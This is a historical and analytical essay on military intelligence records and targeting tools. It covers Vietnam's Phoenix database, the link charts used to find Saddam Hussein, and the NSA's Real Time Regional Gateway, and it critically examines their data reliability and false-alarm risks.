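One question on the village form was whether friendly intelligence knew the identities of the Viet Cong's local political members. Answers ranged from "none" to "all", with a separate option for villages that had no such members. An adviser would have had trouble telling a village without any from one where nobody had found them.

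The Viet Cong infrastructure, as Americans called it, included party officials, tax collectors, couriers and propagandists. The CIA's *Everything Senators Might Want to Know About Phoenix*, a paper prepared for questions from Congress, describes them as an "elite leadership and cadre" that supplied the insurgents with intelligence, logistics and recruits. By late 1967 police, soldiers, militias and special units were hunting them, but the CIA conceded that these services seldom coordinated. The Phoenix programme, set up in 1968, was supposed to make the services share what they knew.

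Phoenix worked through district centres, where staff kept lists of suspects and sometimes maps of hamlets with the occupants' names and photographs. *Understanding Civil War Violence through Military Intelligence* (Douglass, 2015) describes how these records were computerised. The Pentagon's research agency began work on a national reporting system in January 1969. Clerks converted dossiers and reports into standard codes, and police staff punched the codes onto cards for an IBM 360, a family of mainframes also used to track trucks in Laos.

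The last version of the database covers 73,712 people and the period from July 1970 to December 1972. Each record held up to 45 facts, including the suspect's age, sex, party membership, place on a blacklist and job, which clerks chose from a list of 485 codes. For someone still at large, the record might note whether a dossier contained a photograph, fingerprints or an arrest order. For someone killed, captured or persuaded to defect, it recorded which force was responsible, how the force had identified the person and whether the force had been looking for that person in particular. Nearly half of the database's cells are blank.

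Douglass matched one record to an interrogation report. A member of a Viet Cong farmers' association, worn down by short rations and government control of his province, gave himself up on 21 March 1971. He was not on any blacklist, and the evidence of his identity was his own confession. Four days later he was in the national database as a "neutralisation", the programme's word for a death, capture or defection. His later interrogation produced 30 pages and details of 52 other people.

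As in his case, clerks created 48,074 of the records, or 65%, only after the person had died, been caught or defected. The other 25,638 began as files on people at large, and only 6.6% of those were updated to show a neutralisation. So about 1,700 of the 49,756 neutralisations, or 3%, started from a computer record of a wanted person.

The computer therefore mostly kept records. District staff searched and linked information on paper, ranked suspects on blacklists and nominated people for capture. In Gaza, by contrast, software would later produce lists of suspects itself. The paper lists mattered more than the database because more than half of the people killed or captured were already on a paper list.

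### Who was in the records

By the official count, the programme neutralised 81,740 people from 1968 to 1972, of whom 26,369 were killed. In the later database, 45% of the neutralised were captured, 31% were killed and 24% defected. Douglass concludes that Phoenix was not predominantly an assassination programme. The figures support him, but the forces that did the killing also supplied the reports, and he notes that some operations far from police offices were underreported. An internal CIA paper had listed persuading a member to defect while staying in place as the first choice, followed by persuading him to come over, capturing him and, as a last resort, killing him, but in practice killings outnumbered defections.

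The records of the dead are the hardest to trust. About 6,100 of the 15,438 people killed, or two in five, had not been on any blacklist. Some may have been real officials whom nobody had noticed, and others ordinary fighters or bystanders who were given a political job title after they died. The Special Police and two militias, the Regional and Popular Forces, accounted for two-thirds of all killings and captures. Douglass acknowledges that the programme claimed credit for some people who died in battle.

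False denunciation was another danger. Agents and informers identified about 40% of those killed or captured, and an informer might accuse a neighbour to escape a debt. The guidelines counted a suspect still at large as "confirmed" if three different sources or one irrefutable source had identified them. The three-source rule was reasonable if the sources were not all repeating the same rumour.

Most of the people caught also ranked well below the leadership. About half held support posts that the programme ranked as lower priority, and about a fifth were full party members. Of the people on the most-wanted list, 65% were still at large. That figure exaggerates the failure, because clerks opened advance files mainly on the important people they hoped to catch. Douglass adds that nobody knows how many insurgents held each rank, so the programme may have caught leaders and helpers roughly in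 proportion to their numbers. Even so, it did not concentrate its captures on leaders.

In 2007 the political scientists Stathis Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher found that confirmed suspects in the files were much less likely to be neutralised than unconfirmed ones, which would mean the guilty were safer than the innocent. Douglass traced the result to a data conversion. The old system stored "confirmed" as 1 or 0, and the conversion turned every 0 into "no", even on records where the question had never applied. As a result, all 48,074 records created after a neutralisation were labelled "unconfirmed". The database can't support the comparison, so the true relationship may run either way.

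Douglass also tested whether the records were consistent. He grouped the Viet Cong's departments by how the government had treated their members, and departments with similar functions ended up side by side. Couriers and supply workers, for example, were mostly swept up in arrests. He remarks that anyone faking the data did it "in a consistent and creative way". The consistency is good evidence against random invention, but weaker evidence that the individual labels were right. If officers tended to record any young woman they arrested on a trail as a "courier", the records would be just as consistent.

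### How the measure became the goal

The British economist Charles Goodhart gave his name in the 1970s to the idea that a statistic stops being reliable once people use it as a target. A hamlet's grade is a clue to how the hamlet is doing until careers depend on it, because officials can then look for ways to raise the grade that do nothing for the hamlet.

The use of the grades changed gradually, and each step was reasonable. The Pentagon wanted to know whether the war in the villages was going well. After each monthly update, staff in Saigon sent the data to Washington, where analysts wrote reports for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Secretary of Defense and the President. The Saigon staff also printed summaries of how many hamlets had moved up or down in each province, and maps marking every hamlet whose security rating had changed. Superiors could use these to compare provinces.

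Analysts used the grades to judge programmes. *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War*, a collection of the Pentagon's wartime studies, includes a June 1968 comparison of grades in hamlets with and without resident Marine teams. Planners also wrote target grades into orders. The Accelerated Pacification Campaign, which began in November 1968, aimed to raise 1,000 contested hamlets to at least a C within three months.

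By then the adviser was scoring a district whose Vietnamese chief he worked with every day, and a rise in the scores reflected well on both of them. He could raise a hamlet's score by making it safer, or by giving it the benefit of the doubt, and a hamlet with 44 points needed only one more to move up a grade. The percentage of people living in secure hamlets could also rise without any hamlet's grade changing. If 60,000 of a province's 100,000 people live in secure hamlets, and the army moves 10,000 others from a contested area into a camp graded C, the secure share rises from 60% to 70%, even though the government controls no more land than before.

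It is hard to say how much of the recorded progress came about in these ways. Simulmatics tested reports from April 1967, before the campaign's target existed, so its results offer little evidence of how advisers graded under pressure. The switch to factual questions made grades harder to inflate, since denying that an attack happened is a bigger step than calling a D a C, but it was still obvious which answers looked better.

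Phoenix had explicit quotas. The national goal for 1969 was 1,800 neutralisations a month, with a share for each province, and the reported total for the year was 19,534, about 90% of the goal. Each neutralisation counted as one, whether it was a province leader who changed sides or a girl who carried letters, though the girl was far easier to catch. A unit short of its quota could also reclassify men it had killed that month as officials. The post-mortem entries and low ranks in the database are what one would expect from such pressure, but they don't prove that it was the cause, because ordinary fighting and poor intelligence would produce similar records.

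Phoenix had no forces of its own and relied on services that had seldom cooperated, so one argument for a quota was that it gave their commanders a reason to do so. But as Douglass points out, the total counted towards a quota can rise because units are finding more of the people on their lists, which was the programme's purpose, or simply because the fighting has intensified or tactics have changed.

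### What the records were good for

Field officers whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed on ground operations said, by nearly three to one, that intelligence collection was inadequate for their needs. The researchers partly blamed a system oriented towards superiors, who asked about the enemy's intentions and the progress of the war. In pacification, commanders most wanted to know where local units and members of the infrastructure were, and letter grades did little to help them find out.

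The best support for keeping files comes from the same study, which found that intelligence for pacification worked best where a database on local insurgents and their leaders had built up over time, and where government forces stayed long enough for residents to believe they would remain. The interviews were few and covered mainly the early years, but the finding is plausible, since a district officer with a good card index can tell which names in a captured letter matter. Douglass defends the programme more broadly. He thinks the government did track many people with verifiable links to the insurgents, and that the programme, like ordinary policing, deterred others by making it risky to work openly for the Viet Cong. The deterrent effect can't be tested with the database, because people who decided not to join left no record.

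The strongest defence of the hamlet grades is that they covered almost the whole country every month in a common form, which no collection of visits or anecdotes could do. They were most useful to people who investigated sudden changes. After the American advisers left, South Vietnamese officials filled in the forms, so they were reporting on their own government's success. The grades continued until January 1974.

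## Link charts and the search for Saddam Hussein

The Phoenix database described suspects one at a time, by rank, job and place on a blacklist. In the same years, American police forces were learning a method that starts from the connections between people. Thirty years later, US soldiers around Tikrit, near Saddam Hussein's birthplace, used this method to search for him with little more than a spreadsheet and a slide program.

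The method was link analysis, and its best-known form came from Anacapa Sciences, a California consulting firm that began training police analysts in 1971 and published its charting technique in 1975. *The application of network analysis to criminal intelligence* (Sparrow, 1991) found that Anacapa charts had become the main form of network analysis in law enforcement.

### Drawing the chart

An analyst starts with surveillance reports, phone records, informants' statements and company papers, and turns them into an association matrix, a grid with the same names down the side and along the top. Wherever the file holds evidence that two people are connected, the analyst marks the square where their row and column meet. Here is a grid for an invented group of seven:

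| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Total links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | | | | 3 |
| B | 1 | – | 1 | | | | | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | – | | | | | 2 |
| D | 1 | | | – | 1 | | | 2 |
| E | | | | 1 | – | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| F | | | | | 1 | – | 1 | 2 |
| G | | | | | 1 | 1 | – | 2 |

According to Sparrow, the training manuals of the FBI and London's Metropolitan Police told analysts to find the person with the highest total, draw that person as a circle in the middle of the chart, and work outwards. A solid line meant a confirmed link and a dotted line an unconfirmed one. A box around several circles meant those people belonged to the same company or institution. Analysts also tried to place close associates near each other and to keep the lines from crossing, so they had to redraw the chart whenever new information arrived.

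Phone records work well in link charts. In telephone toll analysis, each number is a point, and an arrow from the caller to the number called shows how many calls were made. Sparrow thought these charts gave crude clues to a group's command structure. Software later chained such records automatically in Iraq.

Sparrow valued the charts but pointed out that they "do not actually do any analysis". The officer worked out the gang's structure first, then used the chart to communicate it. The software of 1991 let analysts store, stretch and redraw a chart on a screen, but they still chose the links and moved the circles around themselves. Analyst's Notebook, a British program that police forces and armies took up widely from the 1990s, made this sort of charting routine, and later versions added network calculations.

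### A program that did calculate

Such calculations were available long before most police used them. *A Computer-Based Program for Criminal Intelligence Analysis* (Harris and Ford, 1975) describes software that Anacapa and another firm wrote for the California Department of Justice. For each link, the analyst entered a type (such as money or control), a strength from 0 to 99, and a second number for how likely the link was to exist. Weekly delivery of a kilogram of heroin might rate a strength of 90, and a single one-ounce sale 25.

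The program then did arithmetic that no wall chart could. It estimated indirect connections by multiplying strengths along a path, so three links of 0.9 in a row gave 0.73. When the file held two links between the same pair of people, it combined them:

combined strength = s₁ + s₂ − (s₁ × s₂)

The formula combined two reports of 0.6 into 0.84. This makes sense only if the reports reflect separate dealings, which the analyst had to check before entering them.

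The program also listed the ten most central names, scoring each by its weakest connection to anyone else in the file. In the sample case, a fictional crime ring, an analyst who assumed that the most central person was in charge would have been wrong, because two middlemen had the top score of 47, while Alvin Anapopolus, who headed the chain of command, scored 45.

Harris and Ford wanted the computer to support the analyst's reasoning, and their program left the important judgements to the person entering the numbers. The FBI's later prototype, Big Floyd, moved further towards scoring suspects. It compared a person's links with a template of how a given crime usually works, and could infer that someone was probably guilty of embezzlement. But Sparrow found that most agencies still had no automated way to trace longer paths or pick out groups, and were largely unaware that software could do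 either.

### Two ways to be central

Sparrow compared six definitions of "central", two of which matter most here. A person's degree is the number of people to whom he is directly linked, which is the total in the grid above. Betweenness measures how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others, counted over every pair of other people. If several paths tie for shortest, each counts as a fraction.

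In the invented group, A, B and C all know each other, as do E, F and G. D knows only A and E. A and E have the highest degree, with 3 links each, and D is among the least connected. But any message from A, B or C to E, F or G has to pass through D. D therefore lies between 3 × 3 = 9 pairs, so its betweenness is 9. A lies between B or C on one side and D, E, F or G on the other, which makes 2 × 4 = 8 pairs. E scores 8 for the same reason, and the other four score 0.

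The chart might also contain one false record, a report that A and E met, perhaps because a phone company reissued a number and nobody noticed. D would still have the same two links, but messages would no longer have to pass through D, because the chart would link A and E directly.

| Person | Links, original file | Betweenness, original file | Betweenness with false A–E link | Betweenness after police watch B |
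|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 8 | 8 | 20 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 9 | 0 | 18 |
| E | 3 | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| F | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One bad record lowers D's score from the highest to zero, and an analyst who was about to follow D would decide not to. Missing records are just as misleading. If nobody has noticed that A and E meet, the chart wrongly shows D as the indispensable messenger. If the missing record is D's link to E, the chart shows two unconnected groups, and D again scores zero.

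Degree is steadier, since one record can change a person's total by only one. But as Sparrow pointed out, counting links finds "who you know most about". Suppose the police watch B for a month and record three new contacts: his barber, his landlord and a cousin. B now has five links, more than anyone else, so the manuals' rule moves him to the middle of the chart, although the group itself has not changed. He also has the highest betweenness, as the last column shows, because the file contains no other route to the barber.

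This error can reinforce itself, because the person in the middle of the chart attracts more surveillance, which finds more contacts. Sparrow argued that the gaps in police files are never random, because they follow investigators' earlier guesses about who mattered. Statistical research on networks with links missing at random was therefore of little use here. Anacapa's own trainers warned students about the danger.

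Sparrow preferred betweenness to degree for finding a network's weak points, and added that a good target should be hard to replace. He also suggested using the charts to spot aliases, since two names that share many contacts but have no recorded link with each other may belong to one person. He thought the most valuable channels to monitor were often seldom-used ones, such as those that carried orders to the small, closed cells of the Irish Republican Army.

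### The wrong list

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003, and Saddam Hussein disappeared when Baghdad fell three weeks later. The Defense Intelligence Agency had issued a deck of playing cards showing the 55 most wanted members of his regime, and a longer "Black List" named hundreds more. Slate's *Searching for Saddam* (2010) gives the fullest account of the hunt, but it relies heavily on interviews with the soldiers and the interrogator involved, who were describing their own success.

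By 1 May, 15 of the men on the cards had surrendered or been captured, and troops caught 12 more top targets that month. In mid-June they captured Abid Hamid Mahmoud, the Ace of Diamonds, who had controlled access to Saddam as his personal secretary. But he told interrogators that he and Saddam's two sons had separated from Saddam some time before, because Saddam thought they would survive longer apart. The cards ranked people by their government posts, which, as Slate points out, meant nothing once the government had collapsed.

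The Black List had other faults. Lieutenant Colonel Steve Russell, who commanded an infantry battalion in Tikrit, sent his men after a supposedly dangerous operative who turned out to be a 12-year-old boy. Russell blamed many of the errors on confusion over names. An Iraqi man's full name includes his own name, his father's, his grandfather's, his family's and sometimes his home town's. Analysts who expected a first name and a surname had jumbled these parts. Slate reports that once they understood the system, they could read a short family tree from each full name.

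### Charting the families

In mid-June, Colonel James Hickey took command of the 4th Infantry Division's 1st Brigade, which was responsible for the Tikrit region. His intelligence staff had plenty of information about individual insurgents but no overall picture. He asked Major Stan Murphy, his intelligence officer, for a chart of the personal relationships among everyone the brigade had captured or wanted to capture. The staff drew Saddam as a yellow dot in the middle, and the chart came to focus on five families with close ties to him.

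Much of the early material came from people with a grudge and from things soldiers found in houses. Two businessmen came to Russell's office and said Saddam had murdered their father and taken the family's land. They described 25 inner bodyguards, a second tier of 40 that included Saddam's driver and cook, and teams who cleared roads ahead of him. Soldiers raiding a bodyguard's farm found the family photo album, which showed many of these men but did not name them. Informants supplied the names, and the faces were added to the chart.

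Brian Reed, the brigade's operations officer, later wrote a doctoral dissertation about the chart, *Formalizing the Informal* (Reed, 2006). He recalls that interrogation reports on one of the 55 kept mentioning the same four names. Within a week of comparing them with the brigade's other records, the staff had more than a hundred names, and within a month the chart filled a sheet three feet square. The staff also gave people job titles such as "chief of staff" and "chief of operations", based on what each person seemed to be doing for Saddam in hiding.

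Captain Timothy Morrow, Russell's intelligence officer, kept his files in Excel and drew the chart's connections by hand in PowerPoint. A small special operations team in Tikrit had a similar chart, and its interrogator, Eric Maddox, kept adding to it.

### The al-Muslit brothers

The al-Muslit family, which had supplied many of Saddam's inner bodyguards, came under suspicion. Two brothers, Rudman and Mohammad, had served in his security organisation. Both were already on the Black List, but far down among hundreds of names. Russell planned to reach them through their relatives, who were easier to find.

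In October, US forces caught a young cousin, Ahmed. After six hours of questioning, he told Maddox that Mohammad was the one taking orders directly from Saddam. Most American analysts had thought it was Rudman. US forces captured Rudman in early November, and he died of a heart attack within a day. The attacks went on as before, which suggested that Ahmed had been right.

Reed writes that the November arrests confirmed that the brigade's chart was accurate. The chart had the right family, but the analysts had drawn the wrong conclusion about who was in charge. A line from each brother to Saddam shows that both knew him, but not which of them was carrying his orders.

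Maddox had a theory of how to use such a chart to find a missing man at the top of a network. If the man's nephew is a junior member, arresting someone whose job the nephew would inherit forces the nephew into the open, and interrogators can then question him about his uncle. American analysts of organised crime had complained for years that arresting individuals merely opened up promotions for others, and Maddox wanted to exploit those promotions. The approach depends on knowing marriages, family ties and drinking companions well enough to guess who comes next, and in Tikrit those ties were old and fairly stable.

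Rudman's 18-year-old son named two of Mohammad's associates, one of them a driver, Basim Latif. The team's analyst, known only as Kelly, reasonably objected that they were supposed to be working up the chart and Maddox was just adding names to the bottom. Basim was also a cousin of a local security official whose goodwill the Americans needed, and the special operations commander risked his career by holding him. Basim then decided to cooperate.

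The last steps came quickly. A raid on a house in Samarra missed Mohammad but found his son and $1.9 million in cash. The son pointed to a fish farm, where two raids also missed Mohammad but brought in two fishermen. One of them, a cousin of Mohammad's fishing companion, knew of a house in Baghdad. Soldiers raided it and brought back four hooded prisoners without realising who they were. Maddox questioned the companion at two in the morning, hours before his flight out of Iraq, and learned that Mohammad had been arrested with him. He ran back to the prison, pulled off the hoods and found that the third man was Mohammad.

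Within a few hours Mohammad had described a farm near Ad Dawr, south of Tikrit. On the evening of 13 December about 600 soldiers took part in the operation there, but their first search found nothing. Mohammad then pointed to the spot above the hole where Saddam was hiding.

The U.S. Army's own account, *Operation RED DAWN nets Saddam Hussein* (2013), differs on some points. It credits the youngest al-Muslit brother with exposing Basim and calls the key man "Ibrahim al-Muslit". Slate calls him Mohammad Ibrahim Omar al-Musslit, and in the naming system Russell described, Ibrahim would be his father's name. If so, ten years after the capture, the Army was still making the mistake that had spoiled the Black List.

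### What formal measures added

Reed's dissertation analyzed the declassified chart with standard network software. The chart contained 214 people, of whom only 23 had a direct tie to Saddam. Reed left out 17 who had no connection to Saddam's network and counted 388 ties among the other 197. Reed recorded most family and friendship ties once in each direction, so there are 197 × 196 = 38,612 possible ties. The density, the share of these that exist, is about 1%.

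Reed acknowledges that a sparse network could mean either that insurgents were careful about whom they dealt with or that the brigade had missed many links. Sparrow's warning applies here because the staff had built the chart outwards from one man.

The man the brigade called the chief of staff had the most links, with 49 outgoing compared with Saddam's 23. Reed takes this as confirmation of the man's role, but it is weak confirmation because the staff had given him the title based on the same intelligence. Saddam had the highest betweenness, which is unsurprising because the chart began with him.

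One man with a high betweenness score had died in the 1980s. Reed found the result useful because the dead man joined two branches of the family and so suggested a route between them. The score was a fair measure of kinship, since death does not end family relationships, but it was wrong as a measure of who could pass on Saddam's orders in 2003. The software could not distinguish current ties from past ones unless someone had entered the difference.

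Reed also tested which people were interchangeable, meaning they had the same pattern of ties. Two weapons suppliers and a man who provided transport came out as equivalent because the chart put all three under "money and resources". Reed warned that such results depend on how the analyst defines the categories.

The measures did bring out the family structure. The whole chart contained only 11 cliques, groups in which everyone has a tie to everyone else. None had more than three members, and family ties accounted for most of them. The measures also showed that nobody was directly tied to Saddam through insurgent operations alone, since each person with such a tie was also a relative, friend or old associate. But the brigade had already been working on that assumption since the summer.

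The formal analysis might have misled the searchers about people at the edge of the network. Reed concluded that such people might not be much help in finding Saddam, though he allowed for exceptions. The people who did help included a driver and a fisherman. Neither was central by any measure, but both had a short path to Mohammad. On whether formal methods would have made the search quicker, Reed wrote in his dissertation, "I do not know." A proper test would check whether any measure ranked Mohammad above Rudman on the chart as it stood in early October. Reed removed the names before publishing, so outsiders can't easily run this test.

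### How much credit the charts deserve

The most valuable change was that the Americans began looking for Saddam's cousins and bodyguards instead of ministers and party officials. That depended more on knowledge of Iraq than on charting technique. In 1997 the Iraq scholar Amatzia Baram had published an influential paper on Saddam's use of the tribes, and a simple hand-drawn family tree might have pointed to the same people. But the chart let a brigade and a special operations team keep track of more than 200 people over six months and see that an unimportant driver was two steps from Saddam.

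From October on, almost every new lead came from a prisoner. Ahmed identified the right brother, Rudman's son named the driver, Mohammad's son pointed to the fish farm, the fisherman revealed the Baghdad house, and Mohammad revealed where Saddam was. The Army account credits human intelligence first. It comes from the history office of the Army's intelligence school, but the sequence of leads supports it. The chart helped Maddox decide whom to question and what to ask, but it didn't settle which way the search should go, since Kelly saw the same chart and wanted the opposite direction.

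The team captured the prisoners in raids, where it also found the photographs and cash that showed it was close. Each raid produced material for the next, the same cycle of capture and exploitation that special operations forces later made into doctrine. The team was also lucky, most obviously with the fishermen.

The participants' accounts focus on the arrests that helped the search. Reed told Slate that he had expected the last raid to be another "dry hole", like every earlier tip about Saddam's whereabouts. But the accounts give little idea how many such raids there were, and they do not show how many people soldiers detained because of family ties. Without those numbers, nobody can work out the method's false-alarm rate, and Saddam's capture alone does not show how reliable the method was.

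The software in Tikrit stored names and displayed the lines between them. People searched the records, decided who was related to whom, judged who mattered, proposed the targets and approved the raids. Companies such as Palantir later sold armies far more capable tools for this work. But even a PowerPoint chart influenced which homes soldiers raided, because a man's place on it could make him a target when he had no known part in the insurgency.

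### Why it took longer to find bin Laden

American forces captured Saddam within nine months of the invasion, but Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, evaded the United States for more than nine years after the attacks of September 2001. Slate wrote in February 2010, when bin Laden was still at large, that this was partly because Saddam's ties had formed over decades and could not vanish overnight, whereas al-Qaeda could change its structure. In Tikrit the Americans also removed people slowly enough for the chart to stay roughly accurate.

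Marc Sageman, a former CIA officer who studies terrorist networks, went further. He thought al-Qaeda had become a loose "blob" whose connections changed too fast to draw, and that bin Laden was by then a figurehead. He also doubted that points and lines could capture how people are connected, and thought the method was better suited to explaining a group afterwards than to hunting it. His last point fits Reed's dissertation fairly well, but the Tikrit chart helped soldiers during the search, so the point doesn't always hold.

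Geography may explain the difference between the searches for Hussein and bin Laden as much as network structure does. Hickey's brigade lived among the families it was charting and could raid a farm the same night a prisoner mentioned it. Bin Laden was in Pakistan, where the United States could not raid so freely, and he avoided the phone and the internet.

The CIA found Osama bin Laden in 2011 by identifying the courier who carried his messages, after spending years trying to learn the courier's real name. The courier's position was like D's in the invented group. He had few visible links, so counting them would not have singled him out. Until the CIA learned his name, the most important line on the chart was missing.

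## The Real Time Regional Gateway: phone records in Iraq and Afghanistan

Bin Laden could stay off the phone because he was in hiding, but insurgents fighting in Iraq needed phones to coordinate. They often attacked the water and electricity networks but mostly spared the mobile network. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, could collect a great deal of their traffic. In 2006 it began building a system to deliver that traffic to analysts in Baghdad within minutes. The system was first called RT10 and later the Real Time Regional Gateway, or RT-RG.

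Most of the public evidence comes from internal NSA documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, gave to journalists in 2013. Many are staff newsletter articles written to tell colleagues about successes. These articles explain well how the tools worked but rarely mention how often the tools were wrong.

### From 1,000 minutes to one

When US forces intercepted a call in Baghdad in 2006, the record usually went to databases near Washington, which analysts in Iraq had to search remotely. James Heath, the science adviser to the NSA's director who ran the RT10 programme, told colleagues in *RT10* (Heath 2007) that sending and loading the data could take several hours. The data links were also too narrow to carry everything, so filters discarded much of what the sensors picked up, including calls that nobody could tie to a known target. If an analyst learned a bomb-maker's number on Tuesday,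 the records of Monday's calls might already be gone.

RT10 put the storage and the software in Baghdad. The "10" stood for the aim of cutting the delay tenfold in each round of development, and Heath expected the system to bring it down from 1,000 minutes, nearly 17 hours, to one minute. To cover the city, the system had to be able to take in 100 million call records, 1 million voice recordings and 100 million internet records a day.

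Baghdad had four to five million residents, so the target equaled 20 to 25 call records per person per day. People could not have listened to all the recordings. If each lasted one minute, one day's recordings would have kept more than 2,000 linguists busy for an eight-hour shift. These are design figures, and the actual intake may have been lower. In June 2006, planners had expected about 50 million call records a day, according to the NSA's *RT10 Overview* (2006).

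Keeping everything was a change of principle. The approach became known as "collect it all", and Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, was a strong advocate of it. Its great advantage is that once analysts learn a number, they can search past records to see where the phone was last month and whom it called. The drawback is that the vast majority of the stored records are of people who have done nothing wrong.

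Heath also wanted algorithms to search the records that filters used to discard, because they "can reveal new targets of interest". As in the courier example, false alarms could outnumber real targets. If Baghdad had four million phones and a rule wrongly flagged one innocent phone in 1,000, it would flag about 4,000 innocent phones, probably far more than the number of bomb-makers in the city. The NSA had the same problem when it tried using machine learning to score phone users in Pakistan.

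### What the software took over

The planners complained in 2006 that analysts had to match intercepts to informants' reports by hand, using tools that did not work together. They wanted "one-click" reports instead. The main changes look like this:

| Task | By hand | In the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Contact chain | Query each number, look up its contacts, draw the network | One analyst produces the chart in minutes |
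| Map of calls | Gather locations from several databases and plot them | Software colours a satellite image from blue (few calls) to red (many) |
| Likely sleeping place | Search a phone's records for telling events | Software calculates it in advance for every listed target |
| Travelling companions | Find the towers a phone used, pull the other phones on them, compare and rank | Software compares every pair of listed phones in advance |

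Contact chaining replaced the most tedious work. In the NSA's *Hollywood Special Effects?* (2009), an employee posted to Baghdad described showing the tools to officials at the US embassy. The software chained a target's calls, added what other databases held about each contact, and sent the finished network to Analyst's Notebook. The employee said that this "once took weeks". The brigade's staff in Tikrit had needed a month to fill their chart, but somebody had usually vouched that the people linked on it were cousins or friends. A line in the new charts could mean only that one phone had called another.

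The Intercept's *Mission Creep*, a 2019 investigation with Norway's public broadcaster, describes how sleeping places, which the NSA called "bed down" locations, were calculated. The documents give no formula, but a simple version would compare a phone's last record each evening with its first the next morning. Suppose that over 30 nights, both records come from one tower on 18 nights and from a second tower on 6, and the other 6 nights have no usable records. The software would propose the area around the first tower as the sleeping place, because that tower accounts for 18 of the 24 usable nights, or 75%.

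An analyst working by hand would probably reach the same answer, but she would have to read the records first. She might notice that the 18 nights followed a shift pattern and that the tower stood beside a hospital, which would suggest a night porter. Calculating the answer in advance for everyone on the list removes that step. Analysts also see a likely place for a raid before anyone has looked hard at whether the person belongs on the list.

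### Phones that travel together

The gateway's tool for finding companions was called Sidekicks. According to the NSA's *Summary of DNR and DNI Co-Travel Analytics* (2012), the software summarized where each listed phone had been, then compared the summaries to look for pairs of phones that had passed through the same places in the same order, within about ten minutes of each other.

Sidekicks also checked whether two phones could plausibly have travelled together. Suppose phone A registers at a tower at 10:00 and phone B registers at 10:04 at a tower 20 kilometres away. If their owners were in the same car, it would have been travelling at 300 kilometres an hour, so the software drops the pair. Because Sidekicks used the towers' physical positions, it could match phones on different networks, which the NSA's main tool for this job could not. But it depended on accurate tower locations, and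 a list of 10,000 phones would require comparing about 50 million pairs.

The review distinguished people who travel together from people who only travel alike, such as commuters on the same road. It expressed reluctance to exclude apparent commuters, since two of them might have an undiscovered relationship. Keeping them is reasonable when the output is a lead for an analyst to examine, but dangerous if "travels with a known insurgent" goes into someone's file as a fact. Sidekicks at least reported only phones already on a target list, which limited how many strangers it could pull in.

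Analysts already had access to Sidekicks when the review appeared in October 2012. The review suggested that an organisation with no stake in the outcome should test all the NSA's co-travel tools on a common set of cases with known answers. Presumably, no one had yet done this.

### Alerts, voices and the remaining work

Heath's *RT Initiative Overview*, a set of slides on the early system, shows a map on which an analyst could outline an area and receive an alert when a target's phone appeared in it. Text messages scrolled across the same map, and the software could translate them from Arabic. Another program characterised each person's phone use to detect when a target had several phones, had swapped phones or had begun to behave differently.

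The slides also include the form for recording a target's phone, SIM and handset numbers, with a confidence level beside each. Every level shown is 50%, which looks like an unchanged default. If analysts also left it unchanged in practice, users of the software would see a default that looked like an analyst's judgement.

Voice tools searched recordings for chosen words and compared speakers with stored samples. The 2006 planners wrote that this "does not replace linguists", and later staffing supports their view. The Bagram centre that opened in 2009 had posts for 120 linguists among its 250 staff, according to the NSA's *Innovative Super Sized SIGINT Facility Opens in Afghanistan* (2009).

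The number of analysts in the war zones also rose. In the NSA's *What Are the Latest SIGINT Developments in Iraq and Afghanistan?* (2009), Colonel Parker Schenecker, an NSA representative to the US command for the region, said the agency had about two and a half times as many people deployed there as in 2007. He thought the tools had made the agency expert in the "where" of a conversation, but that it now lacked experienced people who could explain what the conversation meant. The gateway had taken over much of the searching and linking, which made the shortage of experienced people more obvious.

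### The weapons supplier's wife

On 30 April 2008 an armour-piercing roadside bomb in south-west Baghdad killed two soldiers of the 1st Brigade, 4th Infantry Division, which had earlier charted Saddam's relatives in Tikrit. According to the NSA's *Follow the 'Honey'* (2008), the agency's support team with the brigade identified four men within 20 minutes because they were celebrating on the phone. Troops caught two of them a week later.

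The team most wanted a weapons supplier and bomb-maker who was third on the brigade's target list. He lived in Shula, a northern district where US forces did not operate, and he took his phone apart when he went home so that nobody could track it there. The analysts studied his movements for three weeks without finding a place for an ambush.

On the weekend of 9 May the analysts noticed that his wife's phone, which had always been in Shula, was in the brigade's own area. They followed it for two days and then proposed a raid to the local battalion. Battalions usually wanted two direction-finding aircraft to support such a raid, so the analysts had to argue for going ahead on phone data. Shortly after the battalion agreed and drafted a plan, the analysts watched the phone travel back north on the gateway's map.

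They guessed that the family spent its weekends in the south. The following weekend the phone reappeared, and they recommended a raid late at night, when everyone would be home. Troops went to the house that the gateway's tools indicated, which belonged to the man's sister. They used a device that imitates a phone mast to confirm that the wife's phone was there, and captured the man.

The software located the phone and displayed its movements, while the analysts thought of looking at the wife, spotted the weekend habit, chose the hour and persuaded the battalion. This is decision support in the ordinary sense, and the software of 2008 probably could not have done the analysts' part.

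A member of the agency's corporate communications staff wrote the article and praised the team for winning the commanders' trust "in the absence of confirmation by other military systems". But the battalion's usual rule had been a safeguard, although an imperfect one, because aircraft that home in on a phone are also tracking the phone, not the person. The imitation mast confirmed the address but could not show whether the husband was inside. The analysts were right this time, but judging the method would require knowing how often they followed a relative's phone to a house where the wanted man was not.

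### Why violence fell in Iraq

The first gateway reached Baghdad in early 2007, when the war there was close to its worst. Attacks across Iraq fell from a peak of 180 a day in mid-2007 to between 15 and 20 a day by 2009.

The NSA and its customers gave the gateway much of the credit for progress in Iraq. At the embassy demonstration, an FBI analyst asked whether the tool was the reason rockets had stopped falling on the Green Zone, the fortified government district, and the presenter nodded. General David Petraeus, who then commanded coalition forces in Iraq, called the NSA's work "a prime reason" for the progress of 2007 and 2008 and credited it with "directly enabling the removal of almost 4,000 insurgents". His praise covers computer hacking as well as phone tracking. It comes from Shane Harris's book *@War*, as quoted in emptywheel's *If the NSA “Won” the War in Iraq* (2014). In Fox News'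 *Inside the NSA's Real Time Regional Gateway*, the NSA's deputy director, Rick Ledgett, attributed a similar claim to an unnamed general but gave the number as "over 4,000".

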